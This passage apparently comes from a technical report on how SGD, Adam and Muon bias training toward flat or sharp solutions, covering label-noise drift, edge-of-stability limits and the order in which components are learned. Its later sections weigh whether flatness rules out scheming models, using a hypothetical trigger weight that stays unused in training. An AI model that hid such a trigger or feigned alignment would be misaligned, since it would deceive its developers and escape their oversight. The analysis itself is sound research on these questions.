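The size of the drift depends on how strong the noise is at each point. Most proofs assume label noise, which means that a fresh random error enters the training target at every step. For a model that otherwise fits perfectly under squared error, the variance of the gradient noise is then proportional to the curvature, σ² = αh, where α is the variance of the label errors. Putting this into the formula for V gives ηα/(2b), which no longer depends on x. The average movement per step becomes

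−(η²·α / 4b) · h′(x)

This drift is gradient descent on the curvature h. It is slow because its speed scales with the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower makes it a hundred times slower. In a valley with several walls of curvature h₁, h₂ and so on, their effects add up, and SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian, tr(H).

Other kinds of noise lead to other measures of sharpness. If σ is the same for every weight at every point, V is proportional to 1/h, and SGD lowers the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures instead. The claim that "SGD minimises the trace of the Hessian" therefore depends on label noise or noise that behaves like it.

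### The slow equation

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, recount how theorists turned this picture into a general result. In 2020, Blanc and colleagues proved that SGD with squared error and label noise moves away from a point on the manifold if and only if tr(H) is not at a local minimum there. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee extended the result to a broad class of smooth losses with a constant learning rate, and showed that momentum does not change it. None of these proofs could follow SGD for the roughly 1/η² steps that the drift needs. Zhiyuan Li, Wang and Arora managed this in the same year, for general gradient noise, with what later authors called the slow stochastic differential equation:

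dζ = P[ Σ∥^(1/2) dW − ½·∇³L(ζ)[Σ̂] dt ]

Here ζ is the position on the manifold, and P projects each movement so that ζ stays on it. One unit of time t corresponds to 1/η² steps. The dW term is random motion caused by Σ∥, the part of the noise that points along the manifold. The other term is the systematic drift. Σ̂ describes how far the parameters fluctuate across the valley, and in the example with a single wall it equals V/η. ∇³L[Σ̂] is the gradient of a weighted sum of the Hessian's entries, where each weight is the matching entry of Σ̂ and is held fixed. It generalises the factor h′(x)·V.

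Under label noise, the gradient noise has no component along the manifold, so the random term disappears. SGD then moves steadily in the direction that lowers tr(H).

### Adam lowers a sum of square roots

Suppose each wall of the valley lies along one weight, the batch size is 1, and Adam's denominators have settled. Noise dominates the gradient near the floor, so the earlier formula for Adam gives the fluctuations of weight i a variance of ησᵢ/(2hᵢ), where σᵢ is its noise level. With label noise, σᵢ is √(αhᵢ), so the variance is proportional to 1/√hᵢ. The gradient is noisier across steep walls, so Adam takes shorter steps there and the weight fluctuates less.

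The average derivative along the valley is half the sum of hᵢ′ times these variances:

(η√α / 4) · Σ hᵢ′/√hᵢ = (η√α / 2) · (the slope of Σ √hᵢ)

Adam therefore lowers the sum of the square roots of the curvatures. If the noise were equally strong for all weights, Adam would divide every weight's update by the same number and would lower the same quantity as SGD. They differ here because label noise is stronger for weights with higher curvature.

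Li and colleagues prove a version of this for valleys that need not line up with the weights. They derive an equation for Adam's slow motion that also describes how its denominators change, and show that at the equation's fixed points under label noise, tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)) is stationary along the manifold. This quantity is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The proof does not show that it falls at every step on the way to a fixed point.

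For example, suppose two solutions on the same manifold have Hessians with the following diagonals:

| Diagonal of the Hessian | tr(H), which SGD lowers | tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)), which Adam lowers |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (9, 0) | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Given two solutions whose curvatures along two weights are (4, 4) and (9, 0), SGD prefers the first and Adam prefers the second. The sum of the curvatures is smaller for (4, 4), at 8 against 9, but the sum of their square roots is smaller for (9, 0), at 3 against 4. Adam therefore favours solutions in which the curvature is concentrated in a few weights.

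Adam's preference also depends on the choice of coordinates, as its individual steps do. If the off-diagonal entries are 4 in the first Hessian and 0 in the second, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the diagonals to (8, 0) and (4.5, 4.5). The traces are still 8 and 9, but the sums of square roots are now 2.83 and 4.24, so Adam now prefers the first solution, as SGD does. A claim about which solution is flatter for Adam therefore has to use the network's own weights as coordinates.

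The constant ε in Adam's denominator can remove this difference between Adam and SGD. If ε is much larger than the noise in every weight, Adam divides all gradients by nearly the same number, and Li and colleagues' formula for positive ε reduces to a multiple of tr(H). DeepSeek sets ε to 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to have this effect in practice.

### Tests on an ellipse, sparse regression and matrix factorisation

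Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss whose minima form a tilted ellipse. Label noise moves SGD to the tips of the ellipse, while Adam stops at points closer to one of the axes, as the formulas predict. On the ellipse (x + y)²/8 + (y − x)²/2 = 1, the Hessian has a diagonal of (0.5, 0.5) at the tip (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.6) at the point (0.95, 1.58). The tip has the lower trace, 1 against 1.6, but the other point has the lower sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, 1.26 against 1.41.

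A larger experiment tested whether Adam's preference helps it find sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The task was to predict a number from 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, of which only 50 mattered. The model's weight on input i was wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where uᵢ and vᵢ were the trained parameters. The Hessian's diagonal entries for these parameters are 4uᵢ² and 4vᵢ², and at the flattest solutions at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero. The trace is then 4·Σ|wᵢ|, and the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries is 2·Σ√|wᵢ|. A weight of 4 on one input and weights of 2 on two inputs have the same trace, 16, but their sums of square roots are 4 and 5.66, so Adam favours putting all the weight on one input.

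As Li and colleagues predicted, Adam needed less data. Its error on new examples dropped almost to zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as the training set grew. They also varied the power p to which Adam raises v, its running average of squared gradients, before dividing by it. Their theory predicts that the optimiser lowers the measure tr(Diag(H)^(1−p)), where p = 0 corresponds to SGD and p = ½ to Adam. Even the smallest positive power they tried, 0.01, produced the sudden drop. Since a power that small hardly changes the measure, Adam's advantage here may not come from the measure alone.

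A sparse solution is simple because it uses few inputs, but AdamW's weight decay does not encourage this kind of simplicity. Anyone making an argument about simplicity therefore has to specify whether it relies on noise or on weight decay.

Matrix factorisation gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues trained products of two and of five matrices to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements, with label noise. At both depths, Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than SGD but a higher trace, as the theory predicts. Its training error was similar to SGD's, but its error on new measurements was higher. The trace matters in this task because, as Gatmiry and colleagues had proved earlier, minimising it is roughly equivalent to minimising the sum of the product matrix's singular values, which favours low rank.

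This agrees with Singh's matrix experiments. But most of Adam's disadvantage in those experiments came from its large steps in weak coordinates, so the drift caused by noise may explain only part of the higher error here.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that Adam and SGD drift to different solutions under label noise, and that neither is better in general. Adam's drift favours sparse solutions when sparsity is aligned with individual weights, while SGD's drift favours low-rank solutions.

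### How far the assumptions fit a large training run

The proof for Adam makes several assumptions, and the training of large models fits them to different degrees.

- **Training is already close to the minimiser manifold.** The manifold must also be smooth, with the same number of curved directions everywhere. A language model whose loss is still falling at the end of pre-training has not reached this stage.
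- **The noise is proportional to the Hessian.** This is less artificial than deliberately added label errors make it sound. The uncertainty about the next word acts as a kind of label noise, and Li and colleagues note that a similar analysis covers the usual language-model loss. The proportionality is only approximate if the model's probabilities are wrong.
- **β2 is extremely close to 1.** The proof requires 1 − β2 to shrink in proportion to η². With η = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this corresponds to a memory of the order of 25 million steps, compared with 20 in DeepSeek's setting. Li and colleagues make the assumption because a faster-changing denominator is hard to track mathematically. In their matrix experiments, 1 − β2 was 0.001, equal to the learning rate instead of its square, and the prediction still held. The result may therefore be less sensitive to β2 than the proof is.
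- **There is no weight decay.** Weight decay moves the weights at a rate proportional to η, while noise moves them along the manifold at a rate proportional to η². At η = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, ηλ is 500 times as large as η². Unless the curvature changes very quickly along the manifold, weight decay could outweigh the drift.

The learning rate must also stay constant. In a real run it falls by a factor of ten or more near the end, which would slow the drift at least a hundredfold. So if the drift matters in pre-training, most of it should happen before the decay, when the loss is further from its minimum.

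Batch size may matter less for Adam than for SGD. Under label noise, SGD's drift is inversely proportional to the batch size. With Adam, a larger batch also makes the fluctuations smaller, but it shrinks the denominators too, which lengthens the steps along the valley. The heuristic calculation above implies that these two effects cancel as long as noise dominates the denominators of all the weights involved.

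The theorem covers several optimizers related to Adam, including Shampoo, for which the sharpness measure under label noise has no explicit formula. It does not cover Muon, which computes its preconditioner from the current momentum matrix instead of a slow average of squared gradients. For a 1×1 matrix, Muon is sign descent, so its fluctuations in a noisy valley should resemble Adam's. For larger matrices, it is unclear which measure of sharpness Muon would lower, so we can't assume SGD's or Adam's measure when arguing about flat minima.

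### Adam's memory can favour sharper regions

Full-batch Adam's bias towards sharper regions occurs without noise. In *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023) traced it to Adam's two running averages, which contain gradients of different ages.

The average age of the gradients in a running average is β/(1 − β) steps. For β1 = 0.9 this is 9 steps, and for β2 = 0.999 it is 999. Call these ages a₁ and a₂. While Adam moves steadily by about η per weight per step, the gradient of weight j k steps ago was roughly gⱼ + k·η·Dⱼ, where Dⱼ is the derivative of the sum Σ|gᵢ| with respect to that weight. The averages are then approximately

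m ≈ gⱼ + a₁·η·Dⱼ
√v ≈ |gⱼ| + a₂·η·Dⱼ·sign(gⱼ)

Dividing m by √v and keeping only terms up to the first power of η gives

m/√v ≈ ( gⱼ + (a₁ − a₂)·η·Dⱼ ) / |gⱼ|

This is the step that Adam without memory would take on a modified loss:

L + η·(a₁ − a₂)·Σ|gᵢ|

As before, the sum Σ|gᵢ| measures sharpness. If a₂ is larger than a₁, the coefficient is negative, and Adam is biased towards regions where the sum is large. For each weight, old gradients affect the denominator for longer than they affect the numerator. Adam therefore takes a shorter step where the gradient has been shrinking, because the denominator is still too large, and a longer step where it has been growing.

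Momentum in ordinary gradient descent has the opposite effect, because the update has no denominator. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) shows that this momentum adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, with coefficient ηβ/(2(1 − β)²), or 190η for β = 0.95. The paper also finds that Lion, an optimiser that steps along the sign of averaged gradients, lacks the bias that AdamW's memory produces. Muon also normalises its momentum directly and has no separate denominator with a longer memory, which suggests that it lacks this bias too, though the argument for single weights does not carry over exactly to matrices.

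A large ε reverses the bias, because Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida find the same kind of penalty in that case. They also trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. The networks did worse on new images when the theory predicted a stronger bias towards sharpness.

### Why the effect of β2 reverses with batch size

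Noise adds a positive term to this coefficient. The table gives the coefficient, before multiplying by η, from Cattaneo and Shigida's 2026 formula for three settings of β1 and β2. Batch sizes are in units of the noise scale.

| β1, β2 | No noise | Batch of 10 noise scales | Batch of 2 noise scales | Batch of 1 noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.9, 0.95 | −10 | −7.2 | 4.1 | 18 |
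| 0.9, 0.999 | −990 | −791 | 4.6 | 999 |

The columns show the reversal described earlier, with β2 hardly mattering at about two noise scales. When β2 is close to 1, the formula is approximately

a₁ − a₂·(1 − 2·(noise scale / b))

When the batch size b is twice the noise scale, the bracket is zero and a₂ drops out. For smaller batches, the bracket changes sign. The effect of β1 also reverses with batch size. With β2 fixed at 0.999, raising β1 favours flatter regions when the batch is much larger than the noise scale and sharper regions when it is much smaller.

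The table gives only rough numbers for small batches, but it shows that β2 can have a large effect on the bias. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and without noise, Adam subtracts 0.002·Σ|gᵢ| from the loss with β2 = 0.95 and about a hundred times as much with β2 = 0.999. An experiment that uses the common default of 0.999 may therefore exaggerate the bias of a large model trained with 0.95.

Cattaneo and Shigida tested the reversal on a 55-million-parameter transformer as well as the 280-million-parameter model mentioned earlier. They trained the smaller model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, until it began to overfit. With small batches, a higher β2 mostly improved the best predictions on held-out text, but this trend gradually reversed as the batch size grew. They compared sharpness at batch sizes of 64 and 4,096, averaging over at least 16 runs for each.

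The larger model, a Llama, is closer to current practice because it was trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine schedule. Training took 96,000 steps with batches of 64 sequences (about 260,000 tokens) or 6,000 steps with batches of 1,024 sequences (about 4 million tokens). Testing two batch sizes can show that a reversal happens but not at which batch size, so the test is better evidence for the predicted direction than for the threshold of two noise scales.

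### How both results can be true

Li and colleagues find that Adam reduces sharpness, while Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida find that it usually favours sharper regions. The results are compatible because they concern different stages of training and use different measures.

The analysis of Adam's memory covers about 1/η steps of training, and the slow equation covers about 1/η². At a learning rate η of 2 × 10⁻⁴, these are 5,000 and 25 million steps. Kimi K2's pre-training took about 230,000 steps, which falls between the two. These figures leave out constants that depend on the network, so the drift along the manifold may still matter in such a run, but we can't assume it had time to finish.

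The negative coefficient comes from full-batch training, while the slow drift exists only because of noise. Cattaneo and Shigida later connected the two by showing that adding enough noise makes the coefficient positive. In the slow equation, β1 doesn't affect the drift, and β2 affects how quickly the denominators adjust but not where Adam settles.

The two measures of sharpness also differ on the manifold itself. Every gradient is zero there, so Σ|gᵢ| is zero for all solutions and does not bias training toward any of them, while the Hessian can still vary between solutions. The bias from memory therefore acts mainly while the loss is still falling. It can influence which part of the manifold training reaches, and noise can then move the weights along the manifold.

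One might argue that noise makes SGD favour aligned models because schemers have a higher tr(H). Applying this argument to a model trained with AdamW would require comparing tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)) in the network's own weights. Using this quantity instead could reverse the ranking, as it did for (4, 4) and (9, 0). It would also require showing that training spent long enough near the minimum and that weight decay did not outweigh the drift. Fine-tuning repeatedly on a small dataset can bring the loss close to its minimum, but such runs are short, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ one unit of time in the slow equation is 10 billion steps.

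## Checking the limits that the learning rate sets on sharpness

Even without noise, the learning rate can keep gradient descent away from sharp solutions, because training becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high for the curvature. Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, since the direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first. Adam and Muon also have stability limits, but those limits apply to other quantities and constrain this eigenvalue much less.

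### The limit for gradient descent

Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηS)·x

If S is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At S = 190, the factor is −0.9, and after 50 steps x has shrunk to 0.5% of its starting value. At S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large. With many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian.

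The curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) shows a typical case, a small image transformer trained with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. Its sharpness rose until it passed 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. This moved the network to a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the oscillations died down instead of diverging. The cycle repeated for the rest of training, with sharpness hovering around 2/η while the loss fell unevenly. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. Why sharpness tends to rise remains unexplained.

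Sharpness falls for the same reason that SGD drifts along a noisy valley. In both cases, side-to-side movement pushes the weights towards lower curvature, but here the movement comes from the step size instead of noise.

Averaging out the oscillations gives a smooth path that Cohen, Damian and colleagues call a central flow. For gradient descent, this path follows the slope of the loss but leaves out any movement that would take the sharpness above 2/η. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up training and confines it to flatter regions. So it is fair to say that full-batch gradient descent avoids sharp solutions, if "sharp" means a sharpness above 2/η.

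### Adam's limit applies after preconditioning

Momentum raises the ceiling. At the edge, the gradient changes sign at every step, and Adam's running average with β1 = 0.9 shrinks such a gradient by a factor of (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) = 19. The limit is therefore 19 times as high:

(2/η) · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) = 38/η

Adam also multiplies the averaged gradient by its preconditioner P, which has an entry of about 1/√v̂ for each weight. The limit of 38/η therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue of PH, the preconditioned Hessian. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives an equivalent condition and links violations of it to sudden jumps in the training loss.

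The derivation treats P as fixed, but Adam keeps changing it. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the limit still holds. In full-batch training on the CIFAR-10 images, the preconditioned sharpness settled near 38/η across a range of learning rates, and it changed with β1 as the formula predicts. With AdamW and several other adaptive optimisers, it also settled near the limit for each optimiser. The main exception was that with Adam at extremely low learning rates, it sometimes levelled off below the limit. Weight decay makes almost no difference to the limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that it replaces 2/η with 2/η − λ, which is 9,999.9 instead of 10,000 at η = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1.

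For example, Adam's limit at η = 0.001 is 38,000. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 50 along one weight. If the typical size of that weight's gradient, √v̂, is 0.001, the preconditioned curvature is 50/0.001 = 50,000, which is above the limit, so the weight is unstable. With the same curvature but a √v̂ of 0.01, the preconditioned curvature is only 5,000, and the weight is stable.

Adam can also end an instability without leaving the sharp region. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises √v̂. When √v̂ rises from 0.001 to 0.00132, the preconditioned curvature falls back to 38,000, while the raw curvature is still 50. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues saw this cycle at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where the preconditioned sharpness stayed level but the raw sharpness kept rising. At a higher learning rate, the instability also pushed the weights into flatter regions.

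Adam's settings therefore affect how sharp its solutions are. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained image classifiers to the same loss, a lower learning rate or a lower β2 led to sharper solutions. They suggest that Adam can stay in a sharp region if its denominators adapt quickly relative to how fast the weights move. Cattaneo and Shigida predict the opposite effect of β2 for large batches, but their analysis assumes small, steady steps and uses a different measure of sharpness, so it may not describe training that oscillates at the edge of stability.

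At a given training speed, Adam reached much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. This depends on the learning rate, since momentum with a low rate reached sharper solutions than Adam with a high one. Still, Adam has no fixed limit on raw sharpness, so an argument that relies on the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, doesn't apply to it.

### How RMSProp makes room for larger steps

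Although Adam can enter sharp regions, oscillation still pushes it towards lower curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues analyze this effect for RMSProp (Adam without momentum), starting with a version that uses a single denominator √v for all weights.

At the edge of stability, this version's actual step size, η/√v, settles at 2/S on average, which is the largest stable step at the current sharpness. The averaged path is then the same as gradient descent with step size 2/S on a loss with a sharpness penalty. The learning rate η no longer sets the step size directly and only controls the strength of the penalty. If β2 is zero, the penalty is about (η²/8)·S, so doubling η makes it four times as strong.

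A higher η can therefore slow training at first, because part of the movement goes into reducing sharpness, but the lower sharpness allows larger steps later. If S has fallen from 200 to 100, the largest stable step has grown from 0.01 to 0.02. To check that this matters, Cohen, Damian and colleagues simulated a path that kept the step size of 2/S but had no penalty. This path lowered the loss faster at the beginning but more slowly over the long run, because it passed through sharper regions where it had to take smaller steps. They report that the same mechanism contributes to the success of full RMSProp, which has a separate denominator for each weight.

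This is compatible with the rising sharpness in the Adam experiments. The penalty makes RMSProp's path flatter than it would be without oscillations, but the unexplained tendency of sharpness to rise can still be stronger than the penalty. The theory covers only full-batch training, so it doesn't predict how large the effect is when gradients are noisy.

### Mini-batches and language models

Minibatch noise lowers the sharpness at which training settles. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch limit at the largest batch size and stayed further below it at smaller ones.

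Cai and Huang (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behaviour in language models of up to 787 million parameters. They count a run as at the edge if a higher learning rate would make a quadratic approximation of the loss diverge but hardly change the real training. By this definition, the edge of stability was common but not universal. It disappeared when the learning rate was low enough, for example after the final decay, and when the batch size fell below a threshold. This threshold correlated with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. Current pre-training runs are therefore more likely to be at the edge of stability because they use very large batches, but less likely near the end, when their learning rates are low.

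Measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes too much computation for most large models, so Kalra and colleagues measure critical sharpness instead. They find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which the optimiser's next step would raise the loss, and define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. To find η_c, they double or halve a guess until they have bracketed it, then narrow the interval, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Critical sharpness covers only the direction of the step, so it can be lower than the largest eigenvalue. By this measure, sharpness kept rising during training in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

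### What the edge of stability means for Muon

For Muon, whether sharpness stays near the limit set by the learning rate depends on how one measures it. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines sharpness for any norm, including the spectral norm that corresponds to Muon. In its experiments, this sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the largest eigenvalue of PH, as one would for Adam. In a small network trained with full-batch Muon and momentum of 0.9, this eigenvalue went well above the expected limit of 3.8/η, yet training did not diverge. One possible reason, which Čović and colleagues suspect but did not test, is that Muon's steps line up poorly with the steepest directions of PH. Another is that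 the limit assumes a slowly changing preconditioner, which Adam has when β2 is high but Muon lacks.

Such a limit may constrain flatness very little, as the case of a single weight shows. Muon is then sign descent, which always moves the weight by η. On the loss ½Sx², it can end up jumping between x = η/2 and x = −η/2, whatever the curvature S is. The gradient at those points has size Sη/2, so the curvature divided by the gradient size is exactly 2/η. Sign descent can therefore be at the edge of stability however large the curvature is, because the limit constrains only the ratio of curvature to gradient.

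In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a ratio of this kind, based on the spectral norm, in a language model with 130 million parameters. They trained the model using Muon without momentum at four peak learning rates between 0.02 and 0.12, for which the limit 2/η is between 100 and about 17. In each run, the ratio approached the limit while the learning rate was held constant.

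When gradient descent reaches the sharpness limit on a one-parameter quadratic, each step exactly reverses the one before, and the loss neither rises nor falls. In the Muon runs, single steps also left the loss about level on average, but they did not reverse one another. The cosine between successive steps, which would be −1 for an exact reversal, had a median between −0.048 and −0.032, so the steps were nearly perpendicular. With momentum of 0.95, close to what DeepSeek uses, the median was 0.712. In runs with 1 billion parameters, single steps again left the loss about level, while the loss fell over the long term. The picture of weights bouncing between two walls therefore does not fit Muon well, and the central-flow results for gradient descent and RMSProp need a separate derivation for Muon.

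### What warm-up, a constant phase and decay do to sharpness

The limit is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so it changes throughout training as the schedule changes the learning rate. The table shows the limit for an AdamW run with β1 = 0.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's learning rates, next to the trend in preconditioned sharpness that Kalra and colleagues observed in smaller GPT-style models trained with AdamW.

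| Stage | Learning rate | Limit (38/η) | Observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way through warm-up | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 million | Falls as warm-up continues |
| Constant phase | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 190,000 | Stays at the limit |
| After the main decay | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 million | Has risen again |

Warm-up pushes sharpness down by lowering the limit. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) reported that the preconditioned sharpness of models trained with Adam adapts to the warm-up schedule. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues then tracked a translation transformer through a warm-up of 40,000 steps to a learning rate of 0.001. The limit fell from 152,000 at step 10,000 to 38,000 at the end of warm-up. With batches of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness first rose to the limit and then followed it down, while with batches of 1,024 it stayed somewhat below the limit.

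The limit stays fixed during the long constant phase, but training can adjust to a sudden change in the learning rate. Chen and colleagues halved or doubled Muon's learning rate at step 7,000 of training a 130-million-parameter model. They compared the curvature along Muon's steps with the level at which a step neither raises nor lowers the loss. Just after the change, the curvature was 50% below that level with the halved rate and 88% above it with the doubled rate. A thousand steps later, the gaps had shrunk to 9% and 0.3%. Doubling the rate raised the loss at first, but that run had the lowest validation loss after the final decay.

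The decay removes much of the pressure towards flatness. A tenfold drop in the learning rate raises the limit tenfold, and Cai and Huang's results suggest that training may then leave the edge. A claim that the learning rate forces the finished model to be flat should therefore use the rate at the end of training, where the limit is weakest. The constant phase might still matter if it led the weights into a flat region that they didn't leave during the decay, but that claim about path dependence needs its own evidence. Fine-tuning with Adam at a rate of 10⁻⁵ has a limit of 3.8 million, 20 times the limit for the constant phase in the table.

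### Flat does not imply simple or benign

Even if training does end at a flat solution, this may say nothing about what the model does. Take a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv, and the loss ½(uv − 1)². Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. Wherever uv = 1, the Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal, so its trace is u² + v²:

| u, v | Output | Trace of the Hessian |
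|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 |

The other eigenvalue is zero, so the trace is also the largest eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit on sharpness for gradient descent is 40. It can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), and from there it would move to a more balanced pair. Gradient descent does favor flatness here, but the two pairs compute the same function.

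Adam's preconditioning reduces the difference in sharpness but doesn't remove it. If the output's typical error is r, the gradients for u and v have typical sizes r·v and r·u, and the preconditioned sharpness is (u + v)/r. The second setting is then about 5 times as sharp as the first, compared with 50 times without preconditioning.

Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017 for neural networks in general, where rescaling the weights can change sharpness arbitrarily without affecting any output. Later researchers proposed measures that rescaling does not change, such as adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% gives the same loss, about 0.0002, at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

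Such measures are somewhat related to how well models generalise. Čović and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Muon, and compared sharpness with the gap between training and validation accuracy. At a fixed learning rate, across 64 runs of each optimiser, the gap's correlation with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was between 0.27 and 0.49, and its correlation with adaptive sharpness was between 0.45 and 0.69. Adaptive sharpness thus accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap.

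The connection between sharpness and generalisation was much weaker across optimisers. At a fixed learning rate, Muon's solutions had an average adaptive sharpness of 0.82, against 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD, but Muon's accuracy gap was not correspondingly smaller. With a decaying learning rate, which gave better accuracy, the order reversed. The averages were 0.71 for Muon, 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD, yet Muon still had the highest validation accuracy. The correlation among models trained with the same optimiser also disappeared. So even if flatness predicts generalisation among models trained in one way, we can't use it to compare a model trained with SGD to one trained with Muon.

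Other evidence is similarly mixed. In Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the Adam settings that gave flatter solutions also generalised better. Cattaneo and Shigida cite many studies in which penalising sharpness improved accuracy on new data, but they note that results are inconsistent for sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling. A penalty could also help for reasons other than flatness. Li and colleagues' experiments on sparse regression and matrix factorisation gave opposite results.

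None of these experiments measured a model's goals or tested for scheming. Cattaneo and Shigida mention recent findings that link sharpness in pre-training to how much performance a model loses when its weights are stored at lower precision, and to how much it forgets in later training. Kalra and colleagues come closest to studying behaviour. They measured the curvature of the pre-training loss along the steps that fine-tuning takes. Models did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the learning rate was high enough for them to leave the low-loss region that pre-training had found, but did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, when they stayed there. This connects curvature to which abilities a model keeps, and a developer might want either outcome.

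Flatness also might not rule out scheming, because a model can have weights that don't affect the training loss. Suppose the two-weight model adds a third weight, w, to its output when it sees a trigger that never occurs in training. The training loss does not depend on w, so w adds nothing to the Hessian, and the solution is as flat with w = 100 as with w = 0. A plan that a schemer never carries out in training could likewise have no effect on sharpness. The weights that detect the trigger might add curvature if small changes to them could set off the detector on training examples. A schemer's reasoning about when to pretend to be aligned would also add curvature, because it runs during training, but so would an aligned model's reasoning about what its developers want. An argument from flatness would have to show which of these contributions is larger, using a measure that rescaling cannot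 change.

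## Checking whether simple features are still learned first

Many arguments about the path of training assume that a model learns simple patterns first, so it picks up a simple proxy goal before the intended one. In the theory behind this assumption, "simple" means low rank, and the rank of the function that the network computes grows step by step. Gradient descent behaves this way in linear networks with small initial weights, but Muon does not, and Adam often doesn't.

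### Why gradient descent learns one component at a time

Consider a network with two weight matrices, U and V, and no nonlinearity, so its output for an input x is VUx. A singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and correct outputs breaks the task into components, each with a strength s. Patterns that are frequent in the data, or that involve large inputs, have high strength. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the weights start small and aligned with the components. Each component then trains independently, as if it had one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second, with the loss

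½(s − uv)²

The gradient for u is −v·(s − uv), which is tiny while v is tiny, and the same is true with u and v swapped. If the two start out equal, their product p = uv changes at the rate

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At first, p grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the time to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Spectral descent is Muon without momentum and with an exact decomposition. Because it discards the gradient's singular values, u and v both grow at a constant speed of 1, whatever s is. If both start near zero, p is about t² until it reaches s at time √s.

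The table follows p for two components with strengths 4 and 1, both starting from 0.0001:

| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral descent, s = 4 | Spectral descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.23 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

At time 2, gradient descent has nearly learned the strong component but only 0.5% of the weak one. The loss then hardly changes for a while, because the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although better solutions exist. Spectral descent doesn't slow down there, because it ignores the size of the gradient. It raises both components together and finishes the weak one first, when the strong one is about a quarter learned. Time units differ between the methods, so the table shows the order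 in which each method learns the components but not which method is faster.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proved that spectral descent learns all components at the same speed, and found that depth brings their finishing times closer together. With L layers, a component of strength s finishes in time proportional to s^(1/L). A component of strength 4 therefore takes four times as long as one of strength 1 in a single layer, twice as long in two layers and about 1.4 times as long in four.

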